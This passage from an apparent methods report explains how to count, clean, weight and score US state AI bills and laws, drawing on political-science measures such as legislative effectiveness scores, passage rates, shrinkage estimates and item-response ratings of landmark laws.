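| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | Broad, to August 11 | 1,065 | 219 |
| NCSL, in Gluck and colleagues | Broad, published October | 1,033 | not given |
| New York University, in Brennen | Full year, without 37 data center laws | not given | 159 |
| Brookings | To October 20 | 386 | not given |
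| Gluck and colleagues, own list | Bills that affect industry | 210 | 20 |
| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | Private-sector rules that apply across industries, to July | 56 | 6 |

Counts of AI bills differ mostly because trackers define an AI bill differently. MultiState includes self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and budget items because its clients care about different things. A law-firm tracker on LexBlog (2026) leaves out government use, insurance, education, deepfakes and elections, among other subjects. Leaving out deepfakes alone would remove nearly half of the 2025 laws that MultiState counts.

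The trackers nearly agree when they count bills on a narrow subject. Brennen counts more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, with 14 enacted. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, counts close to 100 chatbot bills, with at least a dozen enacted. People agree more on what a chatbot bill is than on what an AI bill is.

Different definitions may also explain why the Vanderbilt database has 75 more laws than MultiState but fewer bills. States have to pass budgets, and a budget that mentions AI once counts as an AI law if the definition is broad enough.

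Gluck and colleagues also use "enacted" differently, for bills that have passed both chambers, so nine of their 20 laws were still awaiting a governor's decision. Governor Newsom later vetoed two of the nine, California bills on AI in the workplace and on chatbots for children.

People also keep citing old numbers. In February, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) wrote in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that 38 states had enacted roughly 100 laws in 2025. Brennen counts 39 states by July 1 of that year and 46 by the end. An NCSL staff member told Arizona legislators that roughly 45 states had adopted measures and that NCSL had tracked over 1,200 bills, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*. The February figures look like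 a mid-year count.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Slightly fewer have become law, with Brennen counting 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, against 121 by the same date a year earlier. *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), a Free State Foundation piece that argues for a federal framework, reports that NCSL's tracker held over 800 bills by March 20. MultiState's tracker showed 1,561 that month, according to a copy on the Longterm Wiki.

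Part of the gap between 800 and 1,561 may come from bills left over from 2025. According to MultiState, 44 states began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, and 23 of them let unfinished bills carry over. A tracker that includes those bills from January will start the year with a much higher count than one that includes only new filings.

Legislative calendars also affect comparisons of laws. Brennen reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, down from 39, and suggests that federal pressure may be one reason. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten states in that drop.

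Accurate numbers can also mislead. To counter the idea that big Democratic states dominate AI policy, Winters and Weiland point out that 62 percent of the 2025 laws in the Vanderbilt database came from states Trump won in 2024. But Trump won 31 of the 50 states, which is also 62 percent, so those states passed AI laws at the same average rate as the others.

### Six cleaning steps

The order of the steps matters because the later ones require reading bills, and it saves work to read a shorter list.

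The analyst should write down what counts as an AI bill before opening a database. One rule is to separate bills whose main subject is AI from bills that only mention it. The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from CAID at the University of Denver, does this with its "core" and "adjacent" groups. It found 108 AI-related bills in Colorado, but only 38 had AI as their main subject, and 13 of those 38 became law.

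The adjacent group still needs a search for AI rules inside larger bills, such as New York's safeguards for AI companions, which are in a budget. The count should include only the AI provision, not the whole budget.

**2. Duplicates.** In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers to produce one law. Each pair of companion bills should be counted once, with both bill numbers recorded. MultiState merges New York's pairs in its list of laws but not in its list of introductions, which makes the pass rate too low. If 100 of the 1,136 introductions were second copies, the rate would be 136 out of 1,036, or 13 percent instead of 12.

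Matching on bill numbers alone will miss some entries for the same bill. MultiState lists the RAISE Act as AB 6453 and SB 6953, while Gluck and colleagues list it as S 6453, which combines the Assembly's number with the Senate's letter. CAID's program converts formats so that "SB 123" matches "S123", but a person would have to catch this mismatch.

Copies of a bill in different states should all stay on the list, since each would bind people in its own state, but each needs a label for the family it belongs to. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, worked with Brown University to compare 1,804 state and federal bills by computer, and describes how they borrow and refine one another's language. According to Ball, legislators in nearly 20 states had taken up the template of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by early 2025. With the labels, an analyst can report both the number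 of bills and the number of templates. The number of templates matters for the argument that state laws form a patchwork, since a company can comply with 20 identical laws far more easily than with 20 different ones.

**3. Session.** Each bill needs the date it was introduced, the date it was signed, if it was, and a single year to count it in. Two of the Virginia laws on MultiState's 2025 list were signed in 2024, because Virginia's session began a year earlier than most. When a bill dies and its sponsor files it again, linking the two records prevents multi-year totals from counting the proposal twice.

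**4. Topic tag.** Many bills cover several topics, so a bill should be able to have more than one tag, and the analyst should not add the topic totals together. The eight main topics in Hayden's memo add up to 387 laws, but its list has only 276. Overlap probably also explains why the IAPP cites 589 private-sector bills from NCSL in 2025, while Gluck and colleagues put 10.5 percent of NCSL's bills, or about 108, under "private sector use." A bill on AI in health insurance could count as private-sector in one total and as health in the other.

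**5. Direction tag.** Each provision gets the +1 or −1 that the formula needs. In Montana's SB 212, the provision restricting the government's power to limit private computing scores −1, and the rule on critical infrastructure scores +1. Utah's extension creates no new duty but scores +1 because it keeps the disclosure law in force longer.

**6. Relevance tag.** Adler's first test was a yes-or-no version of this step. A scale from 0 to 1 lets partly relevant items count in part, whereas a yes-or-no test must count them fully or drop them. Two people should score the list separately and compare their scores, because this step depends most on judgement.

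A search that returned the laws below would find seven records, since two of them have companions. For a study of catastrophic risk, cleaning might turn the seven records into this list:

| Provision | Records | Topic | Direction | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 | Frontier models | +1 | 1 |
| New York RAISE Act | 2 | Frontier models | +1 | 1 |
| Montana SB 212, infrastructure | 1, shared with the next row | Critical infrastructure | +1 | 0.3 |
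| Montana SB 212, right to compute | | Computing | −1 | 0.2 |
| Utah SB 332 | 1 | Disclosure | +1 | 0 |
| New York budget, AI companions | 2 | Chatbots | +1 | 0 |

The two Montana scores are illustrative, and readers could reasonably argue for others. In a study of children's safety, the New York budget provision would score close to 1 and SB 53 close to 0, but every other column would stay the same. It is therefore best to store relevance separately, so that someone with a different question can reuse the rest of the list.

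## Weighting a bill by how far it got

A cleaned list still includes both bills that no committee has considered and bills awaiting a governor's signature. The probability factor in the formula for expected policy separates them, so the analyst needs a number for each stage. People choose these numbers by judgment, by how rarely bills reach each stage, or by how often similar bills have passed.

### Points set by judgment

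One online scorecard of state consumer AI laws gives a state 3 points for each law and 1 point for each pending bill that has advanced past its first committee. It subtracts 1 point for each vetoed bill. Bills that have not advanced score nothing.

A ratio of 3 to 1 makes a pending bill worth a third of a law, which is fair if about a third of such bills pass. As a rough check, *Breaking Gridlock* (Volden and Wiseman, 2011) reports that 11,224 bills got out of committee and reached the floor of the US House of Representatives from 1973 to 2002, and 4,910 of them, or 44 percent, became law. A third is therefore a reasonable guess for bills past committee. It would be much too high for newly introduced bills, only 4 percent of which became law, so applying the 3-to-1 ratio to every introduced bill would badly inflate the total.

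Subtracting a point for a veto is odd. Suppose legislators in one state pass three AI safeguards and the governor vetoes them all, while legislators in another state never discuss AI. The first state scores −3 and the second scores 0, although neither has a new law and only the first made any effort. A vetoed bill leaves binding policy unchanged, and as a record of attention it should count for more than a bill that died in committee. Even as a penalty for governors who refuse safeguards, the minus is inconsistent, because it misses a governor whose opposition is so well known that legislators don't bother to send a bill.

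The scorecard also gives older laws slightly less weight each year. This suits a measure of current attention but not a measure of binding policy, since a company has to obey a six-year-old law as much as a new one.

### The Legislative Effectiveness Score

Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, political scientists who direct the Center for Effective Lawmaking, developed a more systematic method, the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which compares how far members of Congress move their own bills. According to the center's *Methodology*, the score follows each bill through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and enactment.

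At each stage a bill reaches, its sponsor earns 1 point if the bill is commemorative (it renames a building, for example), 5 if it is substantive, and 10 if it is also significant, which depends mainly on press coverage. The score is then:

score = (N ÷ 5) × the sum, over the five stages, of (the member's points at that stage ÷ the whole chamber's points at that stage)

N is the number of members, and multiplying by N ÷ 5 makes the average score 1.

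Later stages count for more, even without explicit weights, because the formula divides the credit at each stage among the bills that reach it, and fewer bills reach the later stages. If members introduce 1,000 substantive bills and 50 become law, each introduction gets a thousandth of the credit for the first stage and each law gets a fiftieth of the credit for the last, which is 20 times as much.

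The House totals for 1973 to 2002 show the size of the effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, this calculation leaves out committee action and treats every bill as equally substantive. A sponsor earns one unit of credit for introducing a bill.

| Furthest stage | Bills that got at least this far | Credit for this stage | Total credit so far | Total as a share of a law's | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
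| Introduced | 119,040 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| Reached the floor | 11,224 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 24% | 44% |
| Passed the House | 9,207 | 12.9 | 24.5 | 50% | 53% |
| Became law | 4,910 | 24.2 | 48.8 | 100% | 100% |

A law gets credit for every stage it passed, so it has about 49 times the credit of a bill that never advanced. A bill that passed the House and then died gets half as much credit as a law, which is close to the chance such a bill had of becoming law. Bills that stopped earlier get roughly half the weight that their odds of passage would give them.

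These weights change with the share of a chamber's bills that become law. In the Congress of 2023 to 2025, the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, and the House produced less than one law for every two members (Volden and Wiseman, 2025, *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*). That is roughly 46 introductions per law, about double the earlier ratio, so each law counted for about twice as much relative to an introduction.

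The same report gives an extreme example of why the list needs cleaning first. On March 29, 2023, Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills, none of which went any further. Volden and Wiseman counted them as one bill. Counted separately, they would have added about 5 percent to the House's total for the two-year Congress.

A bill should also be weighted by the furthest stage its text reached, even if it got there in another bill. Between 1973 and 2002, House members introduced 237 bills on prescription drug coverage and cost, and none became law. Volden and Wiseman point out that policy may still have changed through broader health bills. Since the Congress that began in 2021, their scores have credited sponsors whose language ends up in a law someone else sponsored.

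### Extending the score to the states

In *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2024) applied the same formula to 97 state legislative chambers. They classified about 1.8 million bills from 1987 to 2018 and produced 80,344 scores. They left out Kansas because its legislators often don't put their names on bills. They also left out resolutions that pass only one chamber, since these can't have the force of law, so South Carolina's AI Week resolution would get no credit.

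Their software read each bill's official history and assigned it a stage. Research assistants then checked 49,037 bills by hand and judged 95.2 percent of them correctly coded. Of the 2,344 possible errors they flagged, all but 38 concerned the stage. After corrections, the software agreed with the hand checks more than 99 percent of the time. An automated count of AI bills is likely to have most of its errors in the stage too, because each state describes its procedures in its own words.

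The same stage also means different things in different states. Every bill in Colorado gets a hearing, so a hearing there shows little about a bill's prospects or the committee's interest. Legislators in Massachusetts have to file bills that constituents request, and Bucchianeri and colleagues excluded those bills because sponsoring one doesn't show that the legislator supports it.

They tested the scores against a North Carolina survey in which people who work in and around the legislature rate its members' effectiveness. The scores alone explained 46 percent of the variation in the survey rankings, while the share of a member's bills that became law explained 25 percent. This is good evidence that the intermediate stages contain information that a simple success rate misses. But it is evidence about legislators' skill, and a skilled legislator can pass weak laws.

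The formula divides by each chamber's own total, so it measures shares within a chamber and has to be changed before an analyst can use it for a national total of AI bills. If one state enacts a single AI law and another enacts ten of equal strength, dividing by each state's own total makes the single law worth 1 and each of the ten worth 0.1, so the two states tie. For related reasons, Bucchianeri and colleagues warn against comparing a Virginia legislator's score directly with a Tennessee legislator's. A national total needs one set of stage weights for all states, or weights based on each state's passage rates.

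### Using the chance of becoming law

The simplest estimate of a bill's chances is the share of similar bills at the same stage that became law. MultiState's 2025 figures therefore give a newly introduced state AI bill a weight of about 0.12.

Companion chatbot bills from the following year provide a test. By Brennen's count, legislators had enacted 14 of more than 100 by July 1. Weighting 100 of these bills at 0.12 each would have predicted 12 laws. Misreading the 3-to-1 rule and weighting each at a third would have predicted 33.

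Brennen calls chatbots the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026, with laws from eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Yet the success rate for chatbot bills was at most 14 percent, close to the rate for all AI bills the year before. Legislators passed many chatbot laws mainly because they introduced many chatbot bills.

The 14 percent is a snapshot. Some legislatures were still in session on July 1, so the final rate may be higher. A weighted total on that date should give each enacted bill a weight of 1, each bill that died a weight of 0, and each pending bill its remaining chance. If 14 of 100 bills were law, 66 were dead and 20 still had a 10 percent chance, expected policy would be equivalent to 16 laws, before any adjustment for content. (Only the 14 is real here.)

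A bill's stage affects these estimates more than anything else. The last column of the House table shows the chance rising from 4 percent at introduction to 44 percent on the floor. A Brookings article reports a similar pattern over a longer period. Since 1947, an average of 56 percent of the House bills that survived committee became law, compared with 5 percent of those introduced. State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does, so an analyst should use a state's own figures where possible and treat the congressional figures as a rough guide.

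A bill should get a weight of 1 only after the governor signs it, because the governor can still veto it, as happened to two California bills on Gluck and colleagues' list. Illinois's frontier model bill was awaiting a signature when Brennen wrote, and became law that July.

The choice of comparison bills also matters, mostly in the early stages. In Volden and Wiseman's data, success rates by subject range from 1.3 percent for social welfare to 10.4 percent for public lands. Health bills passed at 1.6 percent, less than half the overall rate. Most of that gap arose in committee, where 4.6 percent of health bills survived, against 9.4 percent of all bills. Among bills that passed the House, 44 percent of health bills became law, against 53 percent overall. An analyst should therefore choose the comparison group carefully for a new bill, but can worry less about it for one that has already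 passed a chamber.

Of the 6,020 House bills that Volden and Wiseman class as significant, 32 percent became law, but that is a poor reason to give an important new AI bill a weight of 0.32. They identified significant bills from a yearbook's write-ups at the end of each year, when its editors already knew which bills had advanced, so the 32 percent describes bills that had done well enough to attract coverage. Volden and Wiseman acknowledge that the yearbook may leave out significant bills that were unlikely to move.

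### Estimates for small groups

There are too few frontier model bills to calculate a reliable success rate for them alone. Brennen reports only a handful in 2026. If legislators passed two out of eight, the raw rate would be 25 percent, but it would be 37.5 percent if one more had passed and 12.5 percent if one fewer had.

*Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, 2020), an earlier version of the state paper, describes the same problem with legislators. By raw success rate, someone who passes their only bill ranks above someone who passes two out of four. Brookings found that five House members got every bill they introduced out of committee, and four of them had introduced just one.

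Shrinkage deals with this by pulling the rate for a small group towards the general rate. The analyst adds some imaginary bills that pass at the general rate, then recalculates:

estimate = (general rate × imaginary bills + laws in the group) ÷ (imaginary bills + bills in the group)

With a general rate of 12 percent and 10 imaginary bills, the frontier group has 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 successes out of 18, or about 18 percent. The table applies the same rule to other groups. The numbers are illustrative except the chatbot figures, which round "more than 100" down to 100.

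| Group | Laws | Bills | Raw rate | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single successful bill | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| Half of a small group | 2 | 4 | 50% | 23% |
| Frontier model bills | 2 | 8 | 25% | 18% |
| A group with no successes | 0 | 8 | 0% | 7% |
| Companion chatbot bills | 14 | 100 | 14% | 14% |

A group with two successes in four bills now ranks above a group with one success in one bill, as it should. A group with no successes still gets an estimated chance above zero, and the chatbot rate barely changes because it is based on so many bills.

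The number of imaginary bills is a judgment, but data can inform it. If success rates differ little between subjects, the general rate is a good guide to each one and should get many imaginary bills. Across the 19 subjects in Volden and Wiseman's House data, the typical spread in success rates is about 65 percent of the average rate. If success rates for state AI bills vary by subject to the same degree around 12 percent, a standard calculation gives about 16 imaginary bills, and the frontier estimate falls slightly, to 16 percent.

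Shrinkage corrects only for luck. If frontier bills face richer opponents than other AI bills do, their true chance may be below 12 percent, and pulling the estimate towards 12 would make it too high. The general rate must also match the bill's stage, because applying the 12 percent rate to a bill that has already passed both chambers would ignore most of what the analyst knows about it.

### Costly acts and priorities

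Weighting a bill by its probability of becoming law makes sense for measuring expected policy. For measuring attention, the argument for giving later stages more weight is that they take more effort. Legislators can pass only a small part of the bills they file, so what they choose to pass is better evidence of their priorities than what they file.

Researchers who study government agendas have developed this idea as institutional friction, meaning the obstacles that institutions put between a new demand and a government's response. In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) argue that friction produces long periods of little change broken by sudden large changes, which they call punctuations.

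Suppose public concern about a risk rises from 10 to 20, 30 and then 40 units over four years. Legislators introduce one bill per unit of concern, but pass a law only when concern exceeds 35. The yearly number of bills is then 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the yearly number of laws is 0, 0, 0 and 1.

*Policy Punctuations*, a draft chapter, looks for this pattern in budgets. It counts the yearly changes of each size, from the biggest cut to the largest increase, across every category of federal spending since the Second World War. Friction should produce many tiny changes, a few huge ones and not much in between. Kurtosis measures this shape, and it is higher than a bell curve's when extreme changes are unusually common. Jones and colleagues compared 15 datasets, including budgets, stages of lawmaking, elections and stock prices, and all had more extreme changes than a bell curve would.

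Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) repeated the analysis for the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction increases at later steps of the policy process in all three countries. Bill introductions come early, laws later and budgets towards the end. So yearly changes in the number of bills on a subject should be the smoothest of the three, and changes in its budget the most abrupt. The comparison is imperfect because a budget can rise or fall by any amount, while a count of new laws cannot fall below zero.

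These findings support treating a law as a stronger sign of priority than a bill, but they don't show how much stronger. Kurtosis describes a whole pattern of yearly changes, and there is no way to convert it into a weight of 24 or 49 for a law. A bill can also reach a late stage with little effort. Few people oppose a bill that names a post office, though it goes through the same formal steps as one that regulates an industry.

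Friction is also a reason to keep counting introductions. In the example, concern triples over the first three years while no laws pass, so someone who looks only at laws would miss the build-up. Because laws come in bursts, one year's total is a poor guide to the next, and a total over several years is more reliable.

Friction can also change over time. *Measuring the Stasis* argues that growing polarisation between the parties in Congress has lengthened the quiet periods between sudden changes. If so, a federal law passed today has probably overcome more resistance than a similar one passed in the 1970s, and weights based on old passage rates will undervalue it as a sign of priority.

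### Recorded votes as a shortcut

Roll calls, which record how each member voted, are public and simple to download, but using them to find the bills that legislators took seriously would leave out most laws. In *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, Clinton and Lapinski (2008) matched laws to votes over a century and found that only 11.9 percent of enacted bills had received a recorded vote in the House, 7.9 percent in the Senate and 5.5 percent in both chambers. Congress passed the rest by other means, such as voice votes.

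Across Congresses, the number of laws with a recorded vote was almost uncorrelated with the number of laws enacted (a correlation of −0.007). The Congress of 1929 to 1931 enacted 1,009 laws, and the House recorded a final vote on 14 of them.

Restricting the list to important laws helps, but not enough. The two numbers are correlated among the 3,500 most notable laws of the period, but nearly 46 percent of those laws had no recorded House vote of any kind, and neither did nearly 24 percent of the top 500. The House recorded no vote on the 1935 National Labor Relations Act, which Clinton and Lapinski doubt had overwhelming support, but it recorded a 383 to 3 vote on a 1933 housing loan law.

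Bills that get recorded votes are not a random sample. In the House, a fifth of the members needed for a quorum can demand a roll call, so a recorded vote often happens because some members wanted to put positions on record. Clinton and Lapinski found recorded votes more likely on notable laws and in the session before an election. About 98 percent of laws that gave benefits to particular places or groups had no recorded vote. Weighting AI bills by recorded votes would therefore favour subjects that are useful in a campaign.

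Many states, by contrast, require a roll call to pass any bill, as California's constitution does, so the existence of a roll call there adds no information beyond the bill's stage. The margin can still help estimate whether legislators could override a veto, since they may have the votes if both chambers passed the bill by more than two thirds.

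## Rating what a law requires

The stage weight is 1 for every law in force, so SB 53 gets the same weight as a law that sets up a study group. The content score distinguishes between them. Analysts can base that score on reputation, by finding out which laws informed people considered important, or on the text, by reading what each law requires.

### Rating laws by reputation

Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) examined whether Congress passes fewer major laws under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber. Mayhew relied on other people's judgments to find laws that were "both innovative and consequential". The first of two searches, Sweep One, used judgments made at the time, including coverage in the New York Times and the Washington Post. Sweep Two used later policy histories, which could pick up laws whose importance few people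 noticed at first.

In *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994*, Clinton and Lapinski count 216 laws on Mayhew's updated Sweep One list, out of 16,933 that Congress passed in the period it covers. Sweep Two has 197 out of 15,878. Mayhew concluded that divided government made little difference to the number of major laws.

A law's reputation partly reflects how much people fought over it, as Mayhew acknowledged, and the same is true of AI laws. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the worry behind SB 53 as a "semi-sentient" model escaping its developer's control. That is one of three dangers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The others are expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A rating based on press coverage would partly measure how newsworthy the law is.

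Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, sorted all 17,663 laws of the period into four groups, from landmark to trivial. To escape the bottom group, a law needed at least a mention in one of the two newspapers or in the Congressional Quarterly Almanac, a yearbook. By Clinton and Lapinski's count, only about 13 percent of laws managed it. The answer to Mayhew's question then depended on which laws Howell and colleagues counted:

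| Laws counted | Change under divided government |
|---|---|
| Landmark laws, as people judged them at the time | About 30 percent fewer |
| Landmark laws that only later histories recognised | Significantly more |
| Important laws below landmark level | No substantive change |
| Trivial laws | More |

Mayhew found no effect because the combined list added the first two rows together, and they move in opposite directions. A raw count of all laws would be worse. Suppose a Congress under unified government passes 10 landmark laws and 500 trivial ones, and a Congress under divided government passes 7 and 550. The raw count rises from 510 to 557 while the number of landmark laws falls by 30 percent. (Only the 30 percent comes from the study.)

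Howell and colleagues prefer to study the politics of lawmaking using judgments made at the time, because these reflect what politicians and journalists thought was at stake. Judgments made in hindsight are more useful for measuring binding policy.

### Treating raters as exam questions

When lists disagree, an analyst could choose one or average them all. For 1981, Mayhew lists two important laws, while *Landmark Legislation* by Stathis, a historian of Congress, lists six. Clinton and Lapinski combine the lists using an item-response model, which examiners use to estimate students' ability from their answers while allowing for the difficulty of the questions. Here each law is a student, each rater is a question, and a mention is a correct answer. They applied the model to 37,766 federal laws and 20 raters:

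1. Each law has a true significance, z, that nobody can observe directly.
2. Each rater perceives z with some error, and mentions the law if its perceived significance is above the rater's own threshold.
3. The chance of a mention is e^(βz − α) ÷ (1 + e^(βz − α)). Stricter raters have a higher α. Raters who judge significance more precisely have a higher β, so their chance of mentioning a law rises more steeply with its significance.
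4. Clinton and Lapinski estimate every z, α and β together from the pattern of mentions. A rater who mentions very few laws gets a high α, and one whose choices fit well with everyone else's gets a high β.
5. Features of each law, such as the number of pages about it in the Congressional Record, provide a starting estimate of z, which the mentions then adjust.

The table applies the formula to four civil rights laws, using the published values of z, α and β.

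| Law | z | Howell and colleagues' top three groups | Stathis's list | Mayhew's Sweep One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act of 1964 | 1.86 | Over 99% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Civil Rights Act of 1960 | 1.04 | Over 99% | 85% | 97% |
| Three-year extension of the Civil Rights Commission, 1967 | −0.15 | 85% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Relief for a war widow, with a one-year extension of the commission, 1963 | −1.49 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

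A mention in Howell and colleagues' top three groups shows only that a law wasn't trivial, since even the 1967 extension had an 85 percent chance of being mentioned there. A mention in Sweep One is much stronger evidence that a law was important. Counting mentions would therefore be misleading, because several from lenient raters can be weaker evidence than one from a strict rater.

The model can also compare laws from different periods. Mayhew's lists start after the Second World War, and Peterson applied the same method to earlier decades, so the two never rated the same law. Stathis covers both periods, which lets Clinton and Lapinski put Mayhew's and Peterson's ratings on one scale.

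Raters mentioned only 3,591 of the laws. The other 34,175 depend on the starting estimates in step 5. A law with ten times as many pages in the record gets a starting z about 1.45 higher, which is slightly more than the gap between the 1967 extension and the Voting Rights Act amendments of 1982. Laws also get a higher estimate if the two chambers needed a conference committee to settle their differences, or if the bill was an omnibus combining many measures.

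Clinton and Lapinski report that the model correctly predicts 98.6 percent of rater decisions. But raters mentioned only about 2 percent of the laws they covered, so predicting that no law is ever mentioned would be right about 98 percent of the time. Adding a second dimension of significance is a more useful test. It did not noticeably improve the fit, which suggests that the raters were judging the same quality.

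The estimates are still imprecise for the highest-scoring laws. The 1964 act scores 1.86 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 scores 1.52, but the standard errors are 0.43 and 0.33, so the gap is too small to establish which mattered more.

### Why AI laws have too few ratings

Fourteen of the 20 raters worked with hindsight, but nobody has written a history of state AI laws from 2025 and 2026. National newspapers also cover few state laws of any kind.

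The trackers from the bill-counting stage are poor substitutes because there are too few of them to distinguish many laws. Three lists allow only eight patterns of mention, so MultiState's 144 laws from 2025 would get at most eight different scores. Page counts could separate the laws further, but analysts would need comparable debate records from every state.

The trackers also have different purposes, whereas Clinton and Lapinski chose raters who were all trying to identify major legislation. Vanderbilt's AI database is meant to include everything, while MultiState's list of private-sector mandates is for companies that need to know which laws apply to them. A law may therefore appear on only one of them because of its type rather than its importance.

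For AI laws, expert lists work better as a check on scores that come from reading the text. If a law scores near the top but none of the experts discusses it, the scorer should reread it.

### Counting binding words

The quickest way to score text is to count words. RegData, a dataset from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, measures how much regulations restrict people by counting the terms "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". The method can cover millions of pages, and anyone who runs it on the same text gets the same answer.

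The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shows how the count can go wrong. The act twice says that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to do something, and the count would treat each "required" as a restriction. To exempt safety reports from freedom of information requests, the act also reprints the state's whole list of exempt records. That list uses "prohibited" 19 times, about matters such as personnel files and paint recycling, and the act reprints it again to allow for other pending amendments.

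Removing the reprinted list would help, but every remaining "shall" would still count the same, whether it requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year or a state agency to update guidance on its website. Word counts are better for tracking how a large body of regulation grows than for comparing a few AI laws.

### Scoring against a list of questions

In Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert's climate index, people answer the same questions about each policy. The index's six measures of intensity include monitoring and integration (whether a policy belongs to a wider package). Two others, budget and implementation, overlap with the enforcement discount, so an analyst who uses all six in the content score should leave those two out of the discount to avoid counting them twice.

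Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, applied a simpler scale to 21 AI governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley declaration and companies' own safety policies. Franklin scored each one on 29 risks:

- **0:** no mention of the risk.
- **1:** a mention, but no operative provisions.
- **2:** specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices.
- **3:** provisions with audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies behind them.

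The average across all 609 pairs of instrument and risk was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories, which gives 168 pairs. Of these, 58 percent scored 0, 30 percent scored 1, 10 percent scored 2 and 2 percent scored 3. Only three or four pairs scored 3, almost all from the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

The distribution is good evidence that most of these instruments mention risks without doing much about them. The average is less useful because it gives too much weight to breadth. A law that strictly enforces rules on one risk scores 3 on that risk, but if it ignores the other 28, it averages 3 ÷ 29, or about 0.1. A declaration that has no effect but mentions all 29 risks in its preamble averages 1.0, about ten times as much.

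One result also needs checking. Franklin reports that no company policy scored 3 on any individual risk, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety policy, gets 2.3 for alignment and control, the category that covers AI systems escaping human control. If 2.3 is an average of scores on individual risks, at least one of them must be 3. Readers can look into discrepancies like this because Franklin published the scores, the supporting excerpts and the reasoning, and invited challenges. But Franklin doesn't mention having a second person score the instruments independently, which would have shown how much the results depend on one reader.

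The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues risks from AI, used a language model to rate more than 1,000 documents from the AGORA database by the risks they cover. The group acknowledges that the model tends to rate some documents as covering risks that they don't address.

This kind of error matters most for rare subjects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents really cover a catastrophic risk. If the model correctly flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it flags 45 + 95 = 140 documents, nearly three times the true number. For a risk that 500 documents cover, the same error rates give 450 + 50 = 500, which is correct. A language model could therefore make a neglected risk look well covered while counting widely covered risks accurately.

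An analyst can correct the total by having people read a random sample to estimate both error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 50 documents. The correction doesn't show which 50, so someone still has to read the 140 flagged documents, which takes a few days, before scoring them individually.

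### A rubric for AI laws

A usable content score can come from five questions about the text:

1. **Whom does it bind?** The scorer should write down the exact class and any thresholds, such as a minimum revenue.
2. **What must they do?** Each duty to tell people something, such as reporting an incident, earns 1 point. Each duty to do something, such as following a safety plan, earns 2. Each ban, or condition that a company must meet before releasing a product, earns 4.
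3. **Who checks?** A law earns 0 points if nobody does, 1 if officials receive reports, 2 if they can also write more detailed rules, and 3 if independent experts inspect.
4. **What is the penalty?** The score is 0 for none and 1 for a fine below 1 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it. A fine of 1 to 10 percent earns 2, and a larger one, or prison, earns 3.
5. **How much of the risk does it cover?** This is the share, from 0 to 1, that comes from the people or companies the law binds.

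content score = (duties + checking + penalty) × coverage

Coverage multiplies the points because a duty does nothing about harm from people it doesn't bind.

The points are judgments about relative effect. Someone who thinks an independent audit is worth more than three reporting duties should change the points before scoring any laws. Routine paperwork, such as registering a company's address, gets no points. The rubric also leaves out start dates, staff and budgets, which are covered by the enforcement discount.

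Coverage concerns whom a law reaches, while relevance, the first factor in the main formula, concerns the law's subject. A strict law on frontier models that exempted the largest developer would be fully relevant to catastrophic risk but have poor coverage.

A law's coverage is the share of the harm that comes from the people or companies it can reach, which can differ widely from the share it binds. All three state frontier laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and most of their duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If 10 of 10,000 AI developers met both tests, those duties would bind 0.1 percent of developers but might still cover 80 percent of the catastrophic risk. A criminal ban on sexual deepfakes binds everyone in the state, but if 60 percent of the harm comes from anonymous accounts or people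 abroad, it covers only 40 percent.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold that covers too many models burdens relatively benign ones, while one that covers too few leaves out dangerous ones. A scorer should reassess a law's coverage every year, because a threshold that catches nearly all of the most capable models today may catch fewer of them once developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

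### Three frontier laws

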